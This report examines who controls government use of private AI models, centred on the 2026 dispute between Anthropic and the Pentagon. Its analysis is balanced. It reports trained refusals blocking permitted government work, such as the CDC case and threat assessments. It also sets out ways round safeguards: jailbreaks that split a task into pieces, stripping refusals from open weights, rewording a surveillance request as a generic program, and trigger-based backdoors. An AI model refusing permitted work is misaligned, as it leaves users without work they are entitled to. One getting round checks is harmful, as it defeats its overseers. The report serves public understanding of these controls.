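# Who controls how governments use private companies' AI models, and the data those models handle

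## What there is to control, and who holds it

Governments now do some of their military, intelligence and office work with large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, analyse documents and, with access to other software, carry out tasks under little supervision. Private companies make nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The US Department of Defense has contracted for Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in August 2025 the company announced an agreement to supply all three branches of the federal government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling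 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

Officials worry that a supplier could dictate or interrupt their work. Developers worry that a customer will use a model for a purpose it is unfit for or that they think is wrong. The means of control include the model's design, the contract terms, the government's buying rules, its power to exclude or compel a supplier, and either party's freedom to walk away. Most of these figured in the dealings between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in 2026 (the "Department of War" in that year's court papers, after an executive order of September 2025). How much each can achieve depends on who holds which parts of the model, because an agency that buys a frontier model seldom gets all of it.

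### The parts of a system in service

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of frontier models ordinarily keep the weights secret, since a copy would give a rival the product. A government customer may therefore use a model for years without possessing it, with its staff sending requests to a machine that someone else operates. Some developers publish their weights, and after that they can't physically control who runs them.

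The machine is a large collection of specialised processors, and few agencies own many of them. A cloud provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services that rents out computing, usually supplies them, using government-vetted facilities for sensitive work. A prime contractor often sits between the cloud provider and the agency. It holds the contract with the agency and may pass on another firm's model. Palantir, whose data-analysis software the US military uses widely, was one route by which Claude reached the Pentagon. The prime contractor typically builds the application that staff use and connects it to the agency's databases.

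The data that passes through the system can also be controlled. The user types a prompt and may attach documents. The agency usually owns this material or has acquired it elsewhere, and it can include commercially available information, meaning data about people, such as phone locations, that anyone can buy from brokers. The output, such as a summary or a piece of code, goes back to the agency. Most systems also keep logs of who asked what and when, sometimes with the full text. Whoever runs the servers normally holds the logs. That is the developer if the agency uses the developer's own commercial service, and otherwise the cloud provider, the prime contractor or the agency itself. The contracts determine whether that party may read the logs, keep them or train on them.

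The contracts form a chain, and the agency may have no direct agreement with the developer. This matters because the developer's usage policy, its list of forbidden uses, binds a customer only through a contract. At the Department of Defense, the partners who ran the platforms agreed to Anthropic's policy.

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, shows how control can be divided in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement, relying largely on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in putting the model on the Department's systems ended when it delivered the model to the Department or a prime contractor. Before approving each new model for operations, the cloud providers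 and the Department tested it with prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests, and it could not read the Department's prompts. A monitoring program recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program could not block anything.

Anthropic can watch for harmful activity on commercial Claude in real time and sometimes intervene, so Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, a lawyers' summary of the ruling, describes Claude Gov as Claude with additional limits on Anthropic's access. People more often describe it as Claude with fewer restrictions on the customer. Both descriptions are correct, and an agency official who has heard only one will have an incomplete idea of what the agency bought.

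### Why a model is unlike a tank or a word processor

A tank's maker keeps some leverage over the army that buys it, through spare parts and repairs. But the army owns the whole tank, everyone knows roughly what it is for, and the maker doesn't try to decide where the army may drive it. A word processor is a closer comparison to an AI model because the customer gets a licence and the vendor keeps issuing new versions, but a word processor doesn't refuse to record what the user types.

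The buyer and seller of a frontier model cannot list all its uses when they sign a contract. The same model can summarise a personnel file and help plan a cyber operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that Claude could be used to identify an object, classify it as a military target and launch a strike on it. The contract therefore has to set rules for uses, including some that neither party has thought of yet. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, none of which required a separate product.

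A model can also refuse a user's request. Developers train in some refusals deliberately. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a written set of broader principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, ran into refusals of this kind while using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The D.C. Circuit counted it in the Pentagon's favour that trained-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks for government users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, however, stressed that the health agency had not been using Claude Gov, and found no sign that it was unhappy with the fix. The California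 court's point seems right about Claude Gov, but a buying agency still has to test a model to find out what it will refuse, because no specification sheet lists every such request.

The developer also continues to train new models. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches an office program. To improve it, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one. An agency that wants the most capable models must therefore keep returning to the developer, which decides each time what to train into them. The agency can test a new model, or decline it and keep the old one, but it does not decide how the model is trained.

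The government's worry about suppliers has most substance here. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that the Department would be running a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. The government later backed away from the suggestion that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service, and conceded that Claude was no riskier as technology than any other such black box, but it still feared what Anthropic might do to future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas, in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform national-security work.

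### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute in outline

- July 2025: The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.
- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.
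- 24 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. He threatened to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to give defence orders priority.
- 27 February: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.
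- 3 March: Hegseth signed formal findings against Anthropic.
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.
- 27 August: The federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one.
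- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

There were two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. Under both, a supply chain risk is a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which allows the government to exclude the supplier. Section 3252, a defence procurement law, covers national security systems, which are the government's information systems for intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines the risk as something that "an adversary" may do. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines it as something that "any person" may do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals judges relied on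 this difference to distinguish their case from the California one. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling did not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

### Four questions about control

There are at least four kinds of control over Claude, and a party can have any one of them without the others. Both sides in the dispute have talked about them as though they were one.

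In an ordinary sale, the developer still owns the model. It keeps its rights in the weights and grants the customer a licence, so an agency may own its servers, documents and results but no part of the model. The developer also keeps the right to train the next version and to choose who gets it.

Anyone with a model's weights and the hardware can physically run it, whether or not they own it. Anthropic owned Claude Gov, but according to the unrebutted evidence, it could neither alter the model nor shut it down once the Department had it in service. If an agency instead reaches a model over the developer's own servers, the developer can cut the connection. Sometimes the government can cut off access itself. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which runs an AI platform for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on it.

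Statutes and the Constitution limit who may use a model and for what, and the contract may set narrower limits. Anthropic's two bans were contractual. If an officer had broken them, the remedy would have been a legal claim, but Anthropic could not see the prompts and might never have learned of the breach. Hegseth nevertheless accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said publicly that military decisions belong to the Department. Yet if Michael's account of the meeting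 is accurate, the complaint has some basis, because a commander who intends to honour the contract and needs an exception during an operation would have to wait for the company's permission.

The answers to the other three questions do not determine who can see the data. A developer may own a model and see nothing that passes through it, as with Claude Gov, while a cloud provider may have the logs of a model it does not own and has no permission to use. The people whom the data describe are not party to any of the contracts. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance concerned these people. He argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

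These questions are easy to confuse. Michael confused them in his memorandum when he said Anthropic's insistence on its terms of service had raised the risk of the company disabling or altering Claude in the middle of a military operation. The terms of service are a matter of lawful use, but whether a developer could disable or alter a model mid-operation depends on where the model runs and who operates the servers.

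## What a developer can enforce through the model and its hosting

Under a usage policy, the customer only promises to follow the developer's rules. To enforce those rules, a developer can train the model to decline certain requests, add a second program that catches them, or keep the model on computers where it can cut off a customer's access. A developer that hands over the model's weights loses most of this control, though it has still decided how the model behaves at delivery.

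### Training a model to decline

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for nerve gas. Developers then train it in further rounds, in which people, or another model working from written principles, compare several possible answers to the same request. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that produce its answers, to make the preferred answers more likely. If the preferred answer is a refusal, the model tends afterwards to refuse that request and similar ones. This tendency lies in the same weights that produce every other answer, so nobody can open the file and read a list of banned topics.

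The refusals therefore work wherever the weights are run, even on a sealed military network with no connection to the developer, and even if nobody is monitoring the prompts.

Trained refusals also block some legitimate requests and let some harmful ones through, because the model has only the text it is given to go by. A public-health scientist asking how a virus spreads may type the same words as someone planning an attack, so cautious training turns the scientist away and permissive training helps the attacker. Users also find phrasings that get past the training, called "jailbreaks", often by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and researchers have removed the refusals from openly published models this way for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

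Anthropic trains Claude on general principles, which makes its behavior harder for a buyer to predict. The D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, whose examples of these principles included "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect for privacy and political freedom. An official could read all of these principles and still not know whether Claude would help with a particular intercepted phone call.

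Training a model is a poor way to enforce the two bans that Anthropic would not give up, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. A model that labels vehicles in drone footage can't detect whether a person will check the label before a missile is fired. Summarising the movements of one phone is ordinary intelligence work, but it becomes mass surveillance when repeated for ten million Americans, and no single request need mention that scale. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" by technical means, and these examples make that finding plausible.

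### The requests that Claude refused

The best-documented refusals are those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered in 2025 while using commercial Claude. In an email the following winter, during negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic called the problem "almost resolved", so the fix evidently took some time.

Government lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC incident. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July hearing in the California lawsuit, records an exchange about the incident between Judge Rita Lin and James Harlow of the Justice Department. Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model. Harlow replied that a guardrail had still blocked a permitted use, and that the Pentagon feared the same thing happening where the lives of soldiers and civilians were at stake. Harlow's concern is reasonable for models in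 general, but the CDC's trouble is weak evidence of how the less restricted Claude Gov would behave.

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists other refusals from the appeals record, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. The list calls for some caution because PJ Media is a conservative commentary site, and its article at one point attributes the majority opinion to the judge who dissented. But the list is plausible, since a model that has learned to avoid violent content and leaked secrets would have trouble with this kind of work. The article adds that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national-security work, which suggests that at least some of the refusals came from other versions.

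The special version, Claude Gov, does seem to have helped with classified documents. According to *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, a forum copy of Judge Lin's March 2026 order, it can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Anthropic also swore that its government customers had only ever given positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions.

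None of this contradicts the D.C. Circuit's statement that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped government tasks more than once, which the majority treated as a continuing fact about the product. In a passage quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority called Anthropic's shaping of what Claude will do a "certainty", while accepting that the company's intentions were good. A commander cares less about why a model refuses a task than about when it does. The majority needed to show only that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about Claude Gov failing, not that it was failing often.

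Claude did not decline anything in two other episodes that people sometimes count as refusals by the model. In the first, Anthropic turned down requests in 2025 from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the Pentagon. The government's filings identified no step by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it.

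### Classifiers that watch the traffic

A classifier here is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads the prompt, the answer or both and scores how likely they are to involve a forbidden use. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model or queue it for staff to read. The developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, so it can respond to a new jailbreak much faster than if it had to train a new model.

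Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. If the system suspected a bad purpose, it switched the user to an earlier model, according to Masnick (2026) in *dario amodei*, the technology blog Techdirt's collected posts on Anthropic's chief executive. Within days of the release, the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a related model available only to vetted organisations. Masnick wrote that a jailbreak prompted the controls.

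Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose an agency sends a million requests a day, 100 of them forbidden, and a classifier catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 95 real violations and about 5,000 innocent requests, so fewer than one flag in fifty will be correct. Blocking everything flagged would stop about 5,000 legitimate requests a day. Reviewing the flags instead would require staff with enough time and, for secret work, security clearance. The classifier would probably do worse at an intelligence agency, where everyday material is full of references to bombs, spies and stolen passwords.

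The classifier also has to sit in the path of the traffic and be able to act, and the developer has to be able to see what it finds. Claude Gov's monitoring program sat in the path of the traffic, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see its scores. The same conditions apply to other suppliers. OpenAI reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, and Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. Whether he was right depends on who can read that layer's findings and what they can do in response.

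### Control of the computers

A developer can suspend a customer by disabling its account if the developer runs the servers or has a cloud provider that will act at its request. The suspension takes effect immediately, and users cannot evade it by rewording their prompts. The developer also needs to know who the customer is and what it has done. If a prime contractor sends many users' requests through a single account, the developer may not be able to identify which user broke the rules.

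Suspending an agency because one office broke the rules also cuts off the offices that didn't. Threatening suspension may be more useful to the developer than carrying it out, but the threat alarms customers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the Pentagon's claim that it could not rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" at any time over its views on AI safety. Anthropic answered that it had no way to control its models after deployment. The Pentagon's fear would be reasonable for a service running on Anthropic's own machines, but on the evidence in the California case, it was wrong about Claude Gov.

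If a developer can shut off access to its model, a government that can give the developer orders can make it do so. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic responded to the controls by shutting off access to both models, so customers who reached them through Anthropic lost access because of a dispute they were not part of.

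Agencies can also block a model themselves, without the developer's help. After President Trump's order of February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude with immediate effect, and Department of Homeland Security leaders called for firewall blocks to keep staff from using Anthropic's tools.

### What Anthropic could do after delivering Claude Gov

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Claude Gov was in service, Anthropic could neither read the prompts nor "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Most of the evidence comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in showing that his company was harmless. No independent engineer's inspection supports the findings. The declaration is still fairly good evidence, because the Department and its contractors ran the systems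 and were well placed to contradict him, but the government offered no evidence that he was wrong. Its lawyers even relied on his description of the Department's testing. Judge Lin used the declaration as technical background because the government's record contained none, and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it.

The government's record never outlined how Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, as Emil Michael had warned it could.

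The two courts' accounts are compatible because they address different stages. The California court was mostly describing what Anthropic could do to a model after the Pentagon had it, while the D.C. Circuit was looking at what Anthropic puts into a model before delivery. Because of what Anthropic puts in beforehand, Claude can decline an officer's request without anyone at Anthropic intervening at the time.

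### Drift, hidden bias and the next model

In his memorandum, Michael warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This seems wrong for a model already in service, because its weights are fixed and Anthropic cannot access them.

Engineers usually use "drift" to mean that an unchanged model performs worse as the world changes. For example, a model trained before an enemy adopts a new type of drone will be worse at recognising that enemy's equipment. This can affect Claude Gov, but the cause is the model's age, and the usual remedy is a newer model. A system's answers may also change because the prime contractor has rewritten the standing instructions that accompany each prompt, or because the databases the model searches have new contents. The agency and its contractors control those changes.

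Hidden bias is harder to dismiss, because fixed weights preserve any flaw the developer trained into the model before delivery. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears in its input, and researchers have built such models to study them. The defence is to test models before deployment, as the Department and its cloud providers did with each new Claude model.

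Suppose testers try 10,000 realistic prompts and see no improper refusal. By a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials), they can be 95% confident that the true rate of improper refusal on prompts of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. Such a test would almost certainly have revealed a guardrail that obstructed everyday work, but it provides almost no evidence about behaviour triggered only by a phrase nobody typed, or about a kind of mission the testers did not think to imitate.

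The Pentagon could have built its case on this gap, but its record did not address whether it could test new models itself, or why testing would miss drift or bias. Harlow came closer to making that case at the July hearing. As Parloff paraphrased him, a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but the Department cannot see inside a frontier model. It also needs the latest models, and with each one it must ask whether someone has slipped in a new guardrail. Judge Lin asked whether drones were any different, since a shipment might contain a hidden component that made them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models were too large and opaque for the Department to inspect as it would hardware.

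Michael Mongan, arguing for Anthropic, conceded that frontier models might be more opaque and that their developers had privileged access to them. But he said this was true of every frontier developer, so it could not explain why the government had singled out Anthropic. He also accused the government of changing its story. He said Emil Michael's memorandum was mainly about control after deployment, and that the government turned to control before deployment only when Anthropic showed it had no control afterwards. Judge Lin agreed that the danger was not unique to Anthropic, because many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

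The worry about a changed successor remains, though it is smaller than the one in the memorandum. For harm to occur, Anthropic would have to train in a restriction without disclosing it, the Department's tests would have to miss it, and an operation would then have to run into it. The Department could also reject a suspect model and keep the old one running, though it would then fall behind. The D.C. Circuit judged the prospect serious enough to act on. Whether Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do this depends on the company's intentions, and the government offered little evidence about those. Harlow suggested that the executive's question about the overseas operation might reflect a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic would build into a later model. That is a lot to infer from one remark that led to no action. Still, a buyer whose supplier openly calls some tasks off limits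 has good reason to test each new model on the tasks nearest to those limits.

### One forbidden request in four places

Suppose an analyst has a file of phone locations covering a whole city and asks a model to list every resident who attended a political protest, with their home addresses. Suppose the developer's terms forbid this wherever the model runs. The table shows what usually applies, though a particular contract may change it.

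| Where the model runs | Who could see the request | What could refuse or block it | Who could cut the analyst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The agency, and the developer as far as its contract allows | Trained refusals and the developer's classifiers | The developer or the agency |
| A commercial cloud | The agency, and the cloud provider as far as its contract allows; the developer only if the provider passes it on | Trained refusals and any classifiers running in that cloud | The cloud provider or the agency; the developer only through the provider |
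| A classified network that holds the weights | The agency and the contractors who run the system | Trained refusals, and any classifier that the operators allow to block | The agency or its contractors |
| An open-weight model on the agency's computers | The agency | Trained refusals until the agency removes them, and any filters the agency adds | The agency |

On the developer's own service, every restraint can apply to the request. The model may decline. If it doesn't, a classifier may detect the combination of protests, names and addresses and block the answer. If the analyst keeps trying, the developer's staff may notice a pattern of flags and suspend the account.

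When an agency uses a model through a commercial cloud, the cloud company sits between the agency and the developer. Amazon, for example, offers Claude on AWS GovCloud, its service for government customers, as The Decoder noted. The same trained refusals apply there, but the developer may learn of the analyst's request only if Amazon reports it, and would have to work through Amazon to stop it. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services. FedRAMP is concerned with how well a service protects data, so an agency would still have to find out for itself which requests the model declines and who can see them.

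On the classified network, Anthropic would not learn if Claude Gov refused the analyst or if its monitoring program gave the prompt a high score. If the model complied, only someone inside the government or its contractors could intervene, so enforcing the ban would depend on the agency's own supervisors and auditors. If the model refused a permitted request, Anthropic could not immediately correct the mistake, because it can't alter the model. The agency would have to rephrase the request, use another tool or wait for a new version.

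With an open-weight model, the agency can train away the model's refusals before the analyst uses it. A licence might forbid the search, but the developer would have no technical means of detecting a breach. The developer could decline to publish its next model, though the agency would still have its copy of the current one.

A careful analyst could get around the trained refusals and the classifiers in any of the four places. Instead of uploading the phone records, the analyst could ask the model for a short program that matches one table of coordinates and times against another. Delivery companies and city planners routinely ask for such programs. The agency could then run the program on its own computers without giving the model any names.

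## Usage policies and negotiated contracts

An analyst can get past a model and its filters by asking for a matching program instead of a list of protesters. Using that program to search for protesters still breaks the developer's terms if those terms bind the agency. Often they bind another company instead, or another document in the same contract overrides them. Some limits, read closely, forbid only what the law already forbids.

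### How a usage policy comes to bind an agency

A developer writes its usage policy alone and can refuse to supply anyone who won't accept it. Anthropic has never provided Claude to a customer without a usage policy, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the D.C. Circuit case. An agency that buys directly from a developer accepts the policy by signing a contract that includes it. Generally, only a contracting officer can commit the US government, so an analyst who clicks "I agree" on a website does not bind the agency.

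The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partners that ran the platforms. These partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy and an addendum for government users. To bind the Department to the bans, a partner had to repeat them in its own contract with the Department, which lawyers call flow-down. If the partner does this, the Department has promised the partner that it will follow the bans. Otherwise, an officer who breaks a ban may put the partner in breach of its agreement with Anthropic, but the Department hasn't breached its contract with the partner.

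In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael wrote that the terms of service were in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", so the Department seems to have regarded them as an agreement between two companies. But the Department had long known about them. Anthropic says the Department raised no objection to the bans when it began using Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the bans were also in force when the Department's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

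A large contract is a bundle of documents that sometimes contradict each other, so it usually includes a clause that ranks them. In the standard federal terms for commercial products, a software licence ranks below the description of what the government is buying and below several of the government's own clauses. If that description lets an agency use a model "for all lawful purposes" but the attached usage policy forbids something lawful, the description prevails and the agency can ignore the ban. To prevent this, the parties can negotiate a different ranking or write the ban into the description itself.

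A developer can also change its usage policy easily. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Neither company needed a customer's consent. Customers worry about this because a developer could tighten its policy halfway through a contract, unless the contract fixes which version applies. Both sides therefore have some reason to negotiate the limits and write them into the contract.

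### What a developer can do about a breach

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a company post about its Pentagon contract, says that OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, "as with any contract". This is optimistic, because the standard federal terms generally require a supplier to keep working while the parties resolve a dispute. Whether OpenAI could do this depends on whether its own contract says something else.

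A developer that supplies its model through a prime contractor is in a weaker position. It usually can't sue the government for breach, because it has no contract with the government, so it has to pursue the prime contractor or persuade it to bring a claim. The usual remedy is money, and the harm to Anthropic would be hard to value if an officer used Claude for a forbidden kind of surveillance. Ending the licence for Claude Gov would make further use unlicensed but wouldn't stop it, since Anthropic cannot shut the model down. The government can leave much more easily, because standard clauses let it end a contract for its own convenience even if neither side has breached it.

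All of this depends on the developer learning of a breach. Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts, and a prime contractor that reports a breach risks losing an important customer. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

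The Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in an overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. A developer that cannot see the prompts has few other ways to learn of a breach. Michael's memorandum counted the question against the company because the executive had asked it during active operations about a use the terms "clearly permitted". The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the operation. The Department had a fair reason to dislike a supplier's staff asking its vendors about a live operation. But if it treats a question as a sign of disloyalty, the developer has hardly any way left to find out about a breach. A clause requiring the agency to report certain uses to cleared staff after the event would address both concerns.

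### The bargaining from December 2025 to March 2026

Anthropic says the Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when the two sides were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called that wording highly unusual. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the wording into all the Department's contracts for AI services, so from then on Michael was defending a rule that applied to every supplier. Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from emails Michael and Amodei exchanged between 4 December and 4 March. The emails became public at the end of June, and Dellinger (2026) published the court document containing them in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*.

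Neither Anthropic's brief nor the California ruling lists the restrictions the company dropped, so the size of that concession is hard to judge.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans it kept. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. This objection could stop applying as models improve. The Decoder, citing the Atlantic, reported that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and had compared them to self-driving cars, which are already safer than human drivers in some situations.

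A better model would make the surveillance problem worse. Fortune (2026) summarised Amodei's argument that AI can assemble location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless alone, into a full portrait of any American. He thought existing law had not anticipated this, so a promise to obey it did not reassure him. In an email of 15 January he presented both limits as engineering advice about how Claude behaves and fails, and said Anthropic was not second-guessing the military. But the company also told the court that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". Both explanations can be sincere, but the Pentagon had some reason to notice the second, because a test might have proved the engineering advice wrong but would not have settled the question of values.

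Michael thought the government, not individual companies, should have the final say, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This position has a practical argument behind it as well as a constitutional one. If every supplier sets its own list of forbidden uses, a commander whose system contains four companies' models has to follow four lists.

The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes how the tone of the negotiations worsened. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". When Amodei repeated his limits, Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Judge Lin nevertheless described the private negotiations as consistently respectful, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Department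 switch to another supplier.

### The disputed telephone call

The quarrel was partly about exceptions to the bans. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael says that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders described a real-time call for permission, and he based on this his charge that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

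Anthropic denies ever saying that it wanted such a role. Lin described the statement as an offer to permit exceptions.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. A company that offers to consider exceptions on request may think it is being flexible, but an official imagining a missile attack takes the same offer to mean that he must call the company before he can act.

The two sides could have avoided the phone call by agreeing on the exceptions in advance. Amodei seems to have tried something similar by treating defensive weapons differently, but Michael rejected the idea: "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". He had a point, since a battery that shields an airfield from missiles also protects the bombers that take off from it. Still, a contract could name particular systems, such as interceptors aimed at incoming missiles, without defining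 "defensive" in general.

### From the ultimatum to "very close here"

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave his ultimatum. The Pentagon sent what it called its final offer overnight on 25 February. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), Amodei replied publicly that the new language "made virtually no progress" on either ban. He had told Michael by email that US law permits some domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

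Michael and Amodei kept negotiating after the deadline had passed and Hegseth had announced the exclusion. In a memorandum dated 2 March, Michael called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that his lawyers had looked at Anthropic's latest draft. He added, "I think we are very close here," and said he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's notice that it was a supply chain risk.

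As Lin found, the email is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. An official who believed that a company might sabotage his weapons would have little reason to be trading drafts with it two days later. The email is weaker evidence about the contract itself, because it records only Michael's opinion that a deal was near and doesn't show which side had moved. Amodei may have thought the remaining disagreement was the important one. The government later argued that it feared Anthropic would alter its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have saved itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If she is right, the dispute over wording had become partly irrelevant.

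### What OpenAI accepted

On 27 February, the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply models for classified work. It published extracts the next day, partly in response to a public backlash, and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It also said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's. But the contract begins by allowing use "for all lawful purposes", then sets several kinds of limits.

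| Terms | Operative words | Kind of limit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for defence work | "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" | A customer's promise that goes beyond the law | Where "mass" and "autonomous" begin |
| OpenAI on weapons | No independent direction of them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Restatement of existing rules | Every case in which no rule requires it |
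| OpenAI on testing | AI in such systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | Restatement of Department policy | What counts as a pass |
| OpenAI on surveillance, 27 February | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | Restatement of existing law | Monitoring under some constraint |
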